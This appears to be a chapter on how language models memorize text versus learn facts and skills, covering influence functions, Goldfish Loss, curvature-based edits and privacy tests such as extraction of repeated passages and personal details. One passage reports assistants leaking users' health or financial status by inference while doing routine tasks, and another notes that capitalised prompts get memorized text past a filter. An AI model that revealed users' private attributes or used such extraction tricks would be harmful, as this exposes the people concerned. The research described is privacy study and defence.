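Altered problems can show that a model has a skill, but not which parts of the corpus it learned the skill from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigates where skills come from using influence functions, the kind of estimate that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used to trace facts.

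Imagine that one document had counted slightly more than the others during training. The model's weights would have ended up slightly different, and so would the probability of any given answer. An influence function estimates this change from the finished model, without retraining:

> influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g(document) is the direction in which training on the document moves the weights, and g(answer) is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The influence is positive if the two directions largely agree and negative if they are opposed. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the model's predictions of its whole corpus get worse as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to changes that would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of the corpus. A score of 1 means the document raises the logarithm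 of the answer's probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues had to approximate it. They also left out the weights in the model's attention layers. To test the resulting influence estimates, they fine-tuned a model on 8,000 reading questions, many of which involved counting or subtraction, then retrained it without 2,000 of them. Accuracy was 38% when they removed the questions with the highest estimated influence and 57% when they removed questions at random, so the estimates clearly identified examples that mattered. But this test was on fine-tuning, and nobody has run it on the pre-training of a model this large.

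The main study used two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, both trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, then ranked 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer. The smaller model's reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the slope of a line between two points. The larger model had the same slope questions and simple equations to solve for x. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered both the steps and the final answer.

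A document that strongly influenced one slope question tended to strongly influence others, even though the numbers differed. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of arithmetic and equations. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, which makes sense because a page about the height of Mount Everest doesn't help with the opening date of a library. Documents also influenced reasoning less than they influenced factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

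To test whether the correlation arose only because the slope questions look alike, Ruis and colleagues used questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, such as one that states that a line's slope is −22 and then asks for the slope. Most of the correlation disappeared with these questions. In the real questions, some of the correlation that similar appearance didn't explain came from the way the models laid out their steps, but most of it seemed to come from the procedure.

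They also looked for each question's answer in the 500 most influential documents. For the factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though they counted an answer as found if its steps were spread across several documents.

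The influential documents for slope questions often explained the method instead. A formula or program for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for all 20 questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one. One of these documents was a short program that divides the difference between two y-values by the difference between the x-values.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ruis and colleagues confirmed that steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions occurred in their sample of documents, outside the top 500. But for slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so the model may have had few answers to use. Duplicates can also hide memorization, as they do in counterfactual scores, because 7 − 4 = 3 may appear in thousands of documents that each have almost no influence.

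The correlations are harder to explain by memorization, since a memorized answer to one slope question doesn't help with another that has different numbers. They suggest that the models learned something general about slopes from documents that demonstrate the method. Ruis and colleagues consider an alternative, that the models relied on rare documents missing from their sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view. The study covers only a few kinds of school mathematics and leaves out anything the models learned from their fine-tuning data.

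### Could it all be recall of similar cases?

A sceptic might accept all these results and still say that the models have no real skill, because a model that calculates a new slope may be recalling a similar problem and changing the numbers. Many studies have found that models do better on problems that resemble common ones in their training data, and Ruis and colleagues do not dispute this. School exercises can't distinguish skill from this kind of recall, because the corpus contains problems similar to nearly all of them.

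Unsolved problems are a better test. One was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to the conjecture, if a low-degree polynomial has values that stay between 0 and 1 and vary appreciably, at least one of its variables must have an appreciable effect on its value. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the bit that has the most effect, until the unread bits barely affect the answer.

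The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) set a research system to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts have since gone over the proof and understood it. Some researchers had built whole research programmes around the conjecture but had proved only special cases, so the system had no complete proof to recall from its training data.

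Other results from the same month support the same conclusion. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate with few additions and multiplications. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that the two proofs establish different bounds, so they are unlikely to be copies of a single forgotten source.

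OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that it was 2. A model that could only repeat what experts had written would have been more likely to argue for 2.

None of this shows that the individual steps were new. PSI credits earlier mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and the model may well have learned their ideas from published papers. Its contribution may have been mainly in choosing which ideas to use and combining them.

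Some proofs may contain more original parts. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years and whose first impression was that the proof contained "a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of representing information. This code would be one of the proof's main components. But she was reacting on the day of the release, when hardly anyone appeared to have understood the proof.

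The proofs also don't show what a model can do alone in a closed-book test. PSI's system ran for days, and Aaronson did not know how much the software around the model had contributed. Nor do the proofs show that other models have learned other skills. For example, a programming model that does well on a well-known set of problems may still have memorized them.

Whether the sceptic can explain the new proofs as recall of similar cases depends on what "similar" means. If it means problems with nearly the same solution, recall can't explain the proofs. If it means any earlier work that used some of the same techniques, recalling similar cases and adapting them is a large part of what human mathematicians do too, and it is compatible with having a skill. Checking whether every step of a proof had a precedent in the corpus would require searching the corpus for each step, which outsiders can't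 do with a non-public model.

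## Does one kind of learning imply another?

To test whether one kind of learning implies another, researchers have to measure at least two kinds in the same model. A model that recites the Oderby notice has stored the sentence about Ilse Marn's birthplace, but researchers still have to test whether it can say where she was born. They also have to test whether a model that can't recite the notice has learned little from it.

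### Reciting a text without knowing its facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. A program chose the employers at random, so a model couldn't infer Anya's employer from the rest of her biography.

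After training on the biographies hundreds of times, the models could predict the first token of a detail correctly more than 99% of the time when given the biography up to that point. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer this kind of question, but to answer it about the other half, they had to use the biographies they had memorized.

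They mostly couldn't. Average accuracy was 9.7%, even with 33% for birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data presented the same facts in more than one way:

| Training data for each person | Accuracy on questions about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
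| Five biographies with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier for employers was correct only 1 to 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies per person, it was nearly always correct before the text had given any of the six details.

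The first model had apparently linked "Meta" to all the details that came before it: Anya's name, her birth date, her birthplace of Princeton and her communications studies at MIT. A question that gives only her name leaves out most of those details. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, this model "encodes" the fact but doesn't "know" it. Varied biographies break the link to the other details, because only her name always comes before "Meta".

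Mixing questions into training from the start can also help, even without rewritten biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. The models first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, a process the researchers compare to studying for a test. Including varied biographies of some people also made the models better at answering questions about people who had only one. This may help explain why models trained on the web can answer questions about people whom few pages mention.

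Models can sometimes use facts they learned by rote. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, taught existing language models invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless symbol and a second name. The symbol might stand for "mother", but nothing in the text revealed this. After 20 passes through 100 facts of each kind, a model with 1.5 billion weights answered ordinary prompts about them correctly 36% of the time. One pass of fine-tuning on half the facts, using a single wording, raised accuracy on new wordings to 76%.

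More thorough memorization led to higher accuracy after fine-tuning. For facts about invented books' authors, accuracy was 35% after three passes of rote learning followed by fine-tuning, 89% after six passes and 98% after ten.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Wu and colleagues put only a symbol between the name and the answer, so the model had little besides the name to link the answer to. Their models had also already trained on ordinary text, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had trained only on biographies. Recitation is therefore weak evidence of knowledge when the corpus states a fact once, in the middle of a longer text, and better evidence when the corpus states it in many ways.

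### Learning facts without the wording

*FictionalQA* lets researchers follow both kinds of learning in the same training run. Its developers had GPT-4o invent events, list each event's details on a fact sheet, and write documents about it in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the developers tested models only on those GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the relevant document. They trained Llama and Gemma models on 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text.

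Multiple-choice accuracy improved within the first five passes through the documents, well before the strongest models could recite all the documents' endings. This is only weak evidence that the models learned facts without the wording, because Llama 3.1 8B improved almost as much on questions about events it had never seen. Its accuracy rose by 13.4 points on events in its training data (from 31.9% to 45.3%) and by 12.9 points on unseen events (from 30.5% to 43.4%), so only about half a point seems to be due to the facts of particular events.

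The rest may have come from learning what answers to this kind of question tend to look like, which the answer options probably made easier. "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, including one about who had discovered something. A model that learned to reject that option would score higher without learning any facts.

The experiment is more informative about which training data favours each kind of learning. Models memorized the fact sheets fastest but improved least on the questions after training on them, and improved most after training on varied documents. When the developers raised the share of invented text to 50% or 100%, the models memorized the wording without any visible period of more general learning. There were only 100 fact sheets, so models saw each one far more often than each document, which may explain part of the difference. Still,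 the results here and from the biographies both suggest that repeating a compact statement favours memorizing its wording, while varying how it is written favours learning the facts.

#### Preventing recitation

Another approach is to stop a model from learning the wording and see what it still learns. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Goldfish Loss for this purpose, and the Apertus team later used it. The training program skips some tokens, such as one in four, when it adjusts the weights. The model still receives these tokens as input, but has to guess them when it generates text.

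Suppose an ordinary model gives each of 256 memorized tokens a probability of 0.999. It will produce the whole passage 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of the tokens, and the model can guess each of those with a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%.

The program must skip the same tokens whenever the passage appears. If it chose them at random each time, the model would eventually learn them all from different copies. Hans and colleagues therefore used a fixed formula to determine whether to skip a token based on the 13 tokens before it. The program then skips the same words in every exact copy of a news report, although it may skip different ones in a copy with different wording.

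Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the Goldfish Loss. The researchers also scored how close the models' continuations were in meaning to the originals. The ordinary model scored 97%, the goldfish model 75%, and a model that had not trained on the articles 5%. The goldfish model therefore retained much of the content without the exact wording. This is good but indirect evidence of factual knowledge, since a continuation can resemble an article in meaning and still get a date wrong.

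In a more realistic experiment, they trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared 50 times each. When the program skipped a quarter or a third of the tokens, the models' continuations of these passages mostly overlapped with the originals no more than those of a model that had never seen them. Scores on standard tests did not fall systematically. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding the Wikipedia passages helped the goldfish models as much as it helped the ordinary one. But BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, so this result doesn't show what the models could recall without one.

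The effect on recitation also holds in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that an ordinary model with 8 billion weights reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, while goldfish models did not, even though their training skipped only 2% of the tokens. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), skipping half the tokens when training models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights reduced exact recitation to near the level for unseen text.

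If the Goldfish Loss skips a quarter of the tokens, a model needs to read about 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. A passage can also clearly change a model that is unable to recite it. Given a set of Wikipedia passages, Hans and colleagues could pick out 88.5% of those in the goldfish model's training data while wrongly flagging only one unseen passage in a thousand. The figure for the ordinary model was 99.75%.

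### Separating recall and reasoning in the weights

If a model recites and reasons with partly different weights, researchers should be able to damage one ability and leave the other mostly intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They used curvature, which the Hessian describes. Curvature is high in directions where moving the weights slightly makes the model's predictions much worse, and low where the predictions barely change.

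For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature because a slight change to the weights along them breaks the recitation. But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose moving the weights in one direction does 100 units of damage to one passage and none to 9,999 others, while moving them in another direction does one unit of damage to each of the 10,000. The average damage is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. Average curvature is therefore low for a direction that matters to only one passage and high for one that many texts rely on.

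Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature for OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. In three of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, they kept the directions with the highest curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They then compared the edited model with the original:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
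| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The original model could complete almost all of a set of 48-token passages from the training corpus and almost all of a set of historical quotations. The edited model could complete 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. A competing method, which learns from a list of passages to suppress, worked about as well on the corpus passages but left the model able to complete 60% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues didn't need such a list to make the edit, although they used memorized passages to decide which layers to edit.

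The edited model could still find an answer in a text, but it had lost some of its ability to recall answers from its weights. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on facts about companies, such as which one a chief executive runs, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. This would be expected if a model stores common facts in directions that it uses for many texts. However, the ranking of facts by frequency was only approximate.

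#### Why did arithmetic suffer?

Arithmetic is usually considered a skill, but the edit damaged it more than it damaged factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. On a set of difficult exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

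Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, in which case its arithmetic is recall. Or it may calculate with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Arithmetic would then be a skill with low average curvature, because most of the corpus doesn't need it. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The second is at least as plausible, because average curvature measures how widely a model uses a direction, not whether the direction holds a memory or a procedure. In the addition models that Du and colleagues trained, undoing the memorization of false answers barely harmed addition. But those models only did addition, so nearly every training example used the same procedure. In OLMo 2, addition is one rare task among many. Ruis and colleagues also found that documents' influence on different sums was correlated, which suggests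 that models don't store each sum separately.

Researchers could test the edited model on sums that the original model could solve but that are too unusual to appear in the corpus. If the edit also reduced accuracy on those sums, the removal of memorized answers couldn't explain the whole decline.

The separation between memory and general ability also depends on which layer researchers examine. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, studied image classifiers small enough to calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data, which a classifier could get right only by memorizing them. When they kept just the 45 directions with the highest curvature in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the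 noise was below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose and fell together as they changed the number of directions they kept.

The results also depended on which data were used to calculate the curvature. In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs false labels. For one of the later layers, curvature calculated from only the correctly labelled photographs separated memorized labels from general ability quite well. Including the falsely labelled photographs weakened the separation. Curvature can therefore help to find weights that a model uses for recall, but it doesn't divide the weights into fixed groups for memory and skill.

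### Why the separation is incomplete

The edit to OLMo 2 also made it worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Reciting a passage may depend partly on the same abilities as writing a new one.

Huang, Yang and Potts tested this idea in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They made two copies of a partly trained Pythia model and continued training both on the same data, but inserted new passages into one copy's data. The other copy was a control that showed how well the model could predict those passages using only its general knowledge of language.

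The control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the passages that the first copy had memorized. For the remaining tokens, the researchers transplanted parts of the first copy's internal state into the control. These transplants could make the control produce the next one or two tokens of a memorized passage, but not more. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the control processed the transplanted state with its own weights. Since the control had never seen the passages, those weights must have come from general training.

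Better language models also memorized longer passages. Models from later in training memorized more than earlier ones, even when they saw the passages the same number of times. They usually memorized ordinary text more easily than the same tokens in random order. General ability therefore makes verbatim memorization easier, and developers shouldn't expect models to stop memorizing as they become more capable. The evidence comes only from the Pythia family, and the transplants used a model with only 160 million weights.

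Huang and colleagues also found that memorized text can survive attempts to remove it. After two removal methods, a model could still recite 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts, and 56% when the researchers tried slightly different prompts. The edit by Merullo and colleagues held up better, but changing the prompts still raised the average length of an exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely.

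These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model may recite a passage by combining general language ability with a small amount of information specific to that passage. Removing the specific information would then stop most recitation and leave reasoning largely intact. Removing everything the model uses for recitation would also damage its ability to write.

#### When accuracy depends on memory

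Feldman's argument about rare examples, which explains why differential privacy can reduce accuracy, also gives reason to doubt that a model could keep its general abilities without memorizing anything. When a kind of example appears only once in the training data, a classifier has no way to determine whether that kind will recur, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize every such example, including many that turn out to be useless. This sometimes means memorizing a wrong label, because no other example reveals the mistake.

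Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and calculated how much training on each image raised the chance that a classifier would label that image correctly. For about 32% of the images, the increase was at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images from the training data reduced accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

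They also looked for new photographs that the classifiers were much more likely to get right after training on a particular memorized image. They found 1,462, only about 3% of the test set, of which 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image. In most cases, the two pictures were visibly similar. Memorizing one example had helped the classifiers with another, as the argument predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that models can also combine features from rare examples they have memorized.

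Feldman's argument gives a reason to accept that language models memorize rare facts, but it doesn't show that they must be able to recite their training data. No general rule predicts that Ilse Marn comes from Hestrel, so a model can't reliably say where she comes from without storing something about her. But it doesn't need to store the sentence that says so. Huang and colleagues note that the passages language models recite tend not to be rare, because a model usually has to see a passage many times to memorize it.

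### What each kind of learning is evidence for

Each row of the table is a test finding, and each column shows how strongly that finding supports another kind of learning. The table applies only when the tester has already ruled out guessing and predictable text.

| Finding | Verbatim memorization | Effect of one document | Factual knowledge | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites a passage | – | Strong if the corpus has only one copy, weak if it has many | Weak if the corpus states the fact in one form, moderate if it states it in many | Very weak: a model can recite a rule without being able to use it |
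| One document changed the model | Weak: a document can improve predictions without making recitation possible | – | Strong if the change is in answers to questions, weak if it is only in predicting the text | Weak: test questions in the corpus can teach their own answers and little else |
| The model answers questions about a fact | Weak: goldfish models retain content that they can't recite | Strong for an arbitrary fact with one source, weak for a widely reported one | – | Weak: knowing a rule is not the same as applying it |
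| The model solves new cases | Weak: OLMo 2 kept its logical reasoning after losing most recitation | Weak: many documents usually demonstrate the same procedure | Weak: the same edit reduced closed-book recall much more than logical reasoning | – |

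## Does little verbatim memorization mean that private information is safe?

A model that can't recite a passage may still know the facts in it, as the experiments with the Goldfish Loss suggest. This matters for privacy because developers often report how rarely their models reproduce training text, and readers may take a low figure as a reassurance about people. Written out as an argument, the reassurance has three steps:

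1. The model reproduces almost none of its training text.
2. If the model held private information about someone, it would reproduce the text that contained it.
3. The model therefore holds little private information about the people in its training data.

There is good evidence that several recent models rarely reproduce typical training text. The argument fails at step 2, because a model can reveal a fact without reproducing the text it came from.

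### What developers report

Google publishes memorization figures for many of its models, including the open-weight family covered in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The developers ran the usual extraction test, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, on a large sample of training passages spread evenly across different sources. They counted a passage as exactly memorized if every token of the continuation matched the original, and as approximately memorized if the continuation differed by no more than 10%.

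*Gemma 2* (2024) reported memorization rates below 0.1%, and the rates for Gemma 3 were lower. The Gemma 3 developers also ran a detector for personal information over the outputs that counted as memorized, and it found none. This result is more convincing because the detector ignores context and so tends to flag too much rather than too little. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same finding for Google's commercial models.

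*VaultGemma* (2025) reports the lowest figure, for a Google model with a billion weights. The developers trained the model from the start with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change it. They tested it on about a million training passages and detected no memorization, exact or approximate. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the training data to reduce recitation and remove certain personal information, but gives no memorization rate.

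All these rates are averages over typical passages, and a tiny share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. VaultGemma's corpus had 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If a model completes none of a million passages drawn at random from a corpus that size, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. The model could still complete as many as about 390,000 passages from the whole corpus. It may also have memorized a passage that an attempt fails to extract, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out.

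The check for personal information also covers only outputs that match a training passage almost word for word, so it would miss Ilse Marn's phone number if the model put it in a new sentence.

### The same fact in other words

Ippolito and colleagues made an early version of this objection in 2022, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a filter that stopped a model from outputting any long run of words from its training data. The model still output memorized passages, with small changes that the filter did not detect. Users could cause this with simple tricks, such as writing the prompt in capital letters.

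Google reported that approximate memorization was, on average, roughly 24 times as frequent as exact memorization in its Gemma 3 models. A test that counted only perfect matches would miss most of this memorized text, and even the 10% criterion would miss a looser paraphrase.

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that privacy researchers pay too much attention to memorization, and describes further cases. Models can reveal information in a different language from the one it appeared in during training. They can also output song lyrics when given a prompt that sounds like the original but shares no words with it.

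Rewording is a more serious problem for privacy than for copyright. A summary of a song leaves out much of what copyright protects, but a reworded medical diagnosis is just as private as the original.

VaultGemma shows that a model can learn facts without reciting any detectable training text. It answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 39.8% for a Gemma 3 model of about the same size. Some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, but a model that had learned no facts should have scored much lower. The answers are public facts, so this result is not evidence that VaultGemma reveals private information.

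### A fact in many records

Differential privacy gives stronger protection than a filter because it limits what a model learns from a record, however the model words it. VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about 1 in 10 billion, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

If we ignore δ for the moment, adding one record can make any outcome at most e² times as likely, or about 7.4 times. If ten records contain the same phone number, the limit applies separately to each. The first can multiply the probability by 7.4, the next can multiply the result by 7.4 again, and so on:

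> e² × e² × … × e² (ten times) = e²⁰ ≈ 490 million

Suppose a model trained without Marn's number would produce it once in a billion attempts. The table shows how far the guarantee would allow that probability to rise.

| Records that contain the number | Largest possible increase | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 times | 55 in a billion |
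| 5 | 22,000 times | 0.002% |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 0.12% |
| 10 | 490 million times | 49% |

δ also grows, from 1 in 10 billion for one record to almost 1% for ten. These are worst-case limits, and ten mentions of a number would probably have a much smaller effect. But with ten records, the guarantee no longer rules out a model that gives the number to almost anyone who asks.

VaultGemma's developers counted a document as a separate record each time they sampled it. They sampled some documents up to seven times, although they sampled those from most sources fewer than three times. If they had sampled the Oderby notice seven times, the limit on its effect would have been a factor of 1.2 million, not 7.4.

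Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a blog post announcing the model, that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single training sequence. If many sequences contain information about a fact, they say, the model can generally provide it. The model has to learn public facts this way to be useful, but differential privacy does not distinguish them from private facts that appear in many sequences.

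Private information often appears in more than one place. Mireshghallah and Li cite a security company that searched a large web archive from December 2024 and found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page.

Sinha and McKenna suggest protecting all of a user's data as a single unit when developers know which data belong to which user. This would help with a collection of private messages. It would protect Marn less if the records about her came from the town council, a newspaper and a neighbour, because each would count as a different user.

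#### Testing VaultGemma on repeated text

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on text that was much more likely to be memorized than a typical passage. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In that collection, the same text always follows the first 50 tokens of each passage. They excluded passages that merely repeat themselves.

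| Model | Exact completions, one attempt | Exact completions, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

VaultGemma did better than an ordinary model from the same family, but the difference is modest, and some of it may be due to VaultGemma's smaller size. The result is consistent with Google's finding of no detectable memorization, because Google sampled passages from across the whole corpus, most of which were probably rare.

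However, the 7.6% is not a reliable estimate of how much VaultGemma had memorized. Diwan and colleagues had no access to its training data, so they couldn't confirm that these passages were in it. They also ran no matched comparison, so some of the passages may have been predictable without memorization.

One of their examples, a SHA-1 hash, is hard to explain by prediction. A SHA-1 hash is a random-looking string of 40 characters that identifies a file. When they gave VaultGemma the first half of one, it produced the second half. Each character has 16 possible values, so the chance of guessing the last 20 is less than 1 in 10²⁴.

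Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details, using common first names such as Alice and David. In 2 of 200 attempts, the model gave information that they could match to a real person through a web search. They acknowledge that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization. A model that combines common names with well-known employers will sometimes describe a real person.

### Attributes a model can work out

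A model can also reveal something about a person that no document states. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. For example, a comment about waiting to make a hook turn suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for this unusual turn at junctions. To infer this, the model needs general knowledge about Melbourne but no training data about the writer.

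More recently, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested what AI assistants reveal about a user when they write to other people on that user's behalf. They gave five models stored notes about invented users. Some of the notes pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as a health condition, a religion or financial trouble. The assistant then had to do a routine task, such as booking a hotel, that didn't require those notes.

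One assistant asked a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It never mentioned diabetes, but the recipient could easily have guessed that the user had it. To measure such clues, Huang and colleagues had a second language model read each reply and make three guesses about the user. They then repeated the tasks without the sensitive notes and subtracted the rate at which the second model still guessed correctly, much like the matched comparisons used to measure memorization.

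The table shows results for assistants that were told to protect the user's privacy. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the attribute.

| Model | Stated the attribute | Let a reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

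A test that searched only for explicit statements would have given three of these models nearly perfect scores. The rate for a single reply would be lower than the table suggests, and a hotel clerk may be less attentive than a language model told to guess. Still, given the control, the reader was probably not relying on chance or on the users' other details.

The sensitive information in this test was in the assistants' stored notes, not in their training data, so it would have been just as exposed if the models had memorized nothing. Memorization rates therefore have little bearing on this kind of privacy risk.

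#### How much research covers these risks?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have neglected inference in favour of more established topics. They collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security. They then used GPT-4.1 to identify 1,322 papers on AI privacy and sort them into five kinds of privacy incident. When they checked samples of 50 papers by hand, the model's labels were 96 to 100% accurate.

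| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% |
| Direct exposure of users' chats, for example through a breach at the provider | 43.6% |
| Inference of personal attributes | 5.8% |
| Leakage through an assistant's tools, documents or messages | 2.0% |
| Gathering scattered public information about someone | 0.2% |

The first two rows add up to the paper's headline figure of 92%. Nearly half of the papers counted in that figure concern the exposure of chats, so 92% is not the share of privacy research that is about memorization. The chat category includes work on encryption and on training models without collecting users' data in one place.

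The category for training data is also broad, covering differential privacy, methods for making models forget data, and the theft of models. It includes some attacks that infer personal attributes, so the 5.8% may understate the amount of work on inference. Many of the papers were written before chatbots were widely used, when assistants that send emails were not yet a practical concern. The count is good evidence that some current risks have received little attention over the decade, but weaker evidence about what researchers are working on now.

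### When the prompt gives the answer away

Testers can also overestimate how much personal information a model has memorized. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many reported leaks are guesses based on clues in the prompt. For example, a model asked for Ilse Marn's email address may answer "ilse.marn@gmail.com" because many addresses follow that pattern. If the guess is right, a tester may wrongly count it as memorized.

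Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained:

> cue score = longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share / length of the answer

They adapted this formula slightly for email addresses and phone numbers. Suppose the prompt gives the Oderby clerk's fax number as 555-0143, and the correct phone number is 555-0142. The first six of the seven digits match, so the cue score is about 0.86. To get the phone number right, the model has to supply only one new digit.

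They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The training corpus was public, so they knew which details it contained. They prompted the models in three ways: with the 100 tokens that came before the detail in the corpus, with a question about a named person, and with a general request such as "Please list some personal email addresses."

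| Prompt given to the largest model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The preceding 100 tokens | 1.08% correct (527) | 0.23% correct (118) |
| A question about a named person | 0.06% correct (172) | under 0.01% correct (12) |
| A general request | 0.29% of those generated were real (140) | 0.28% of those generated were real (2,074) |

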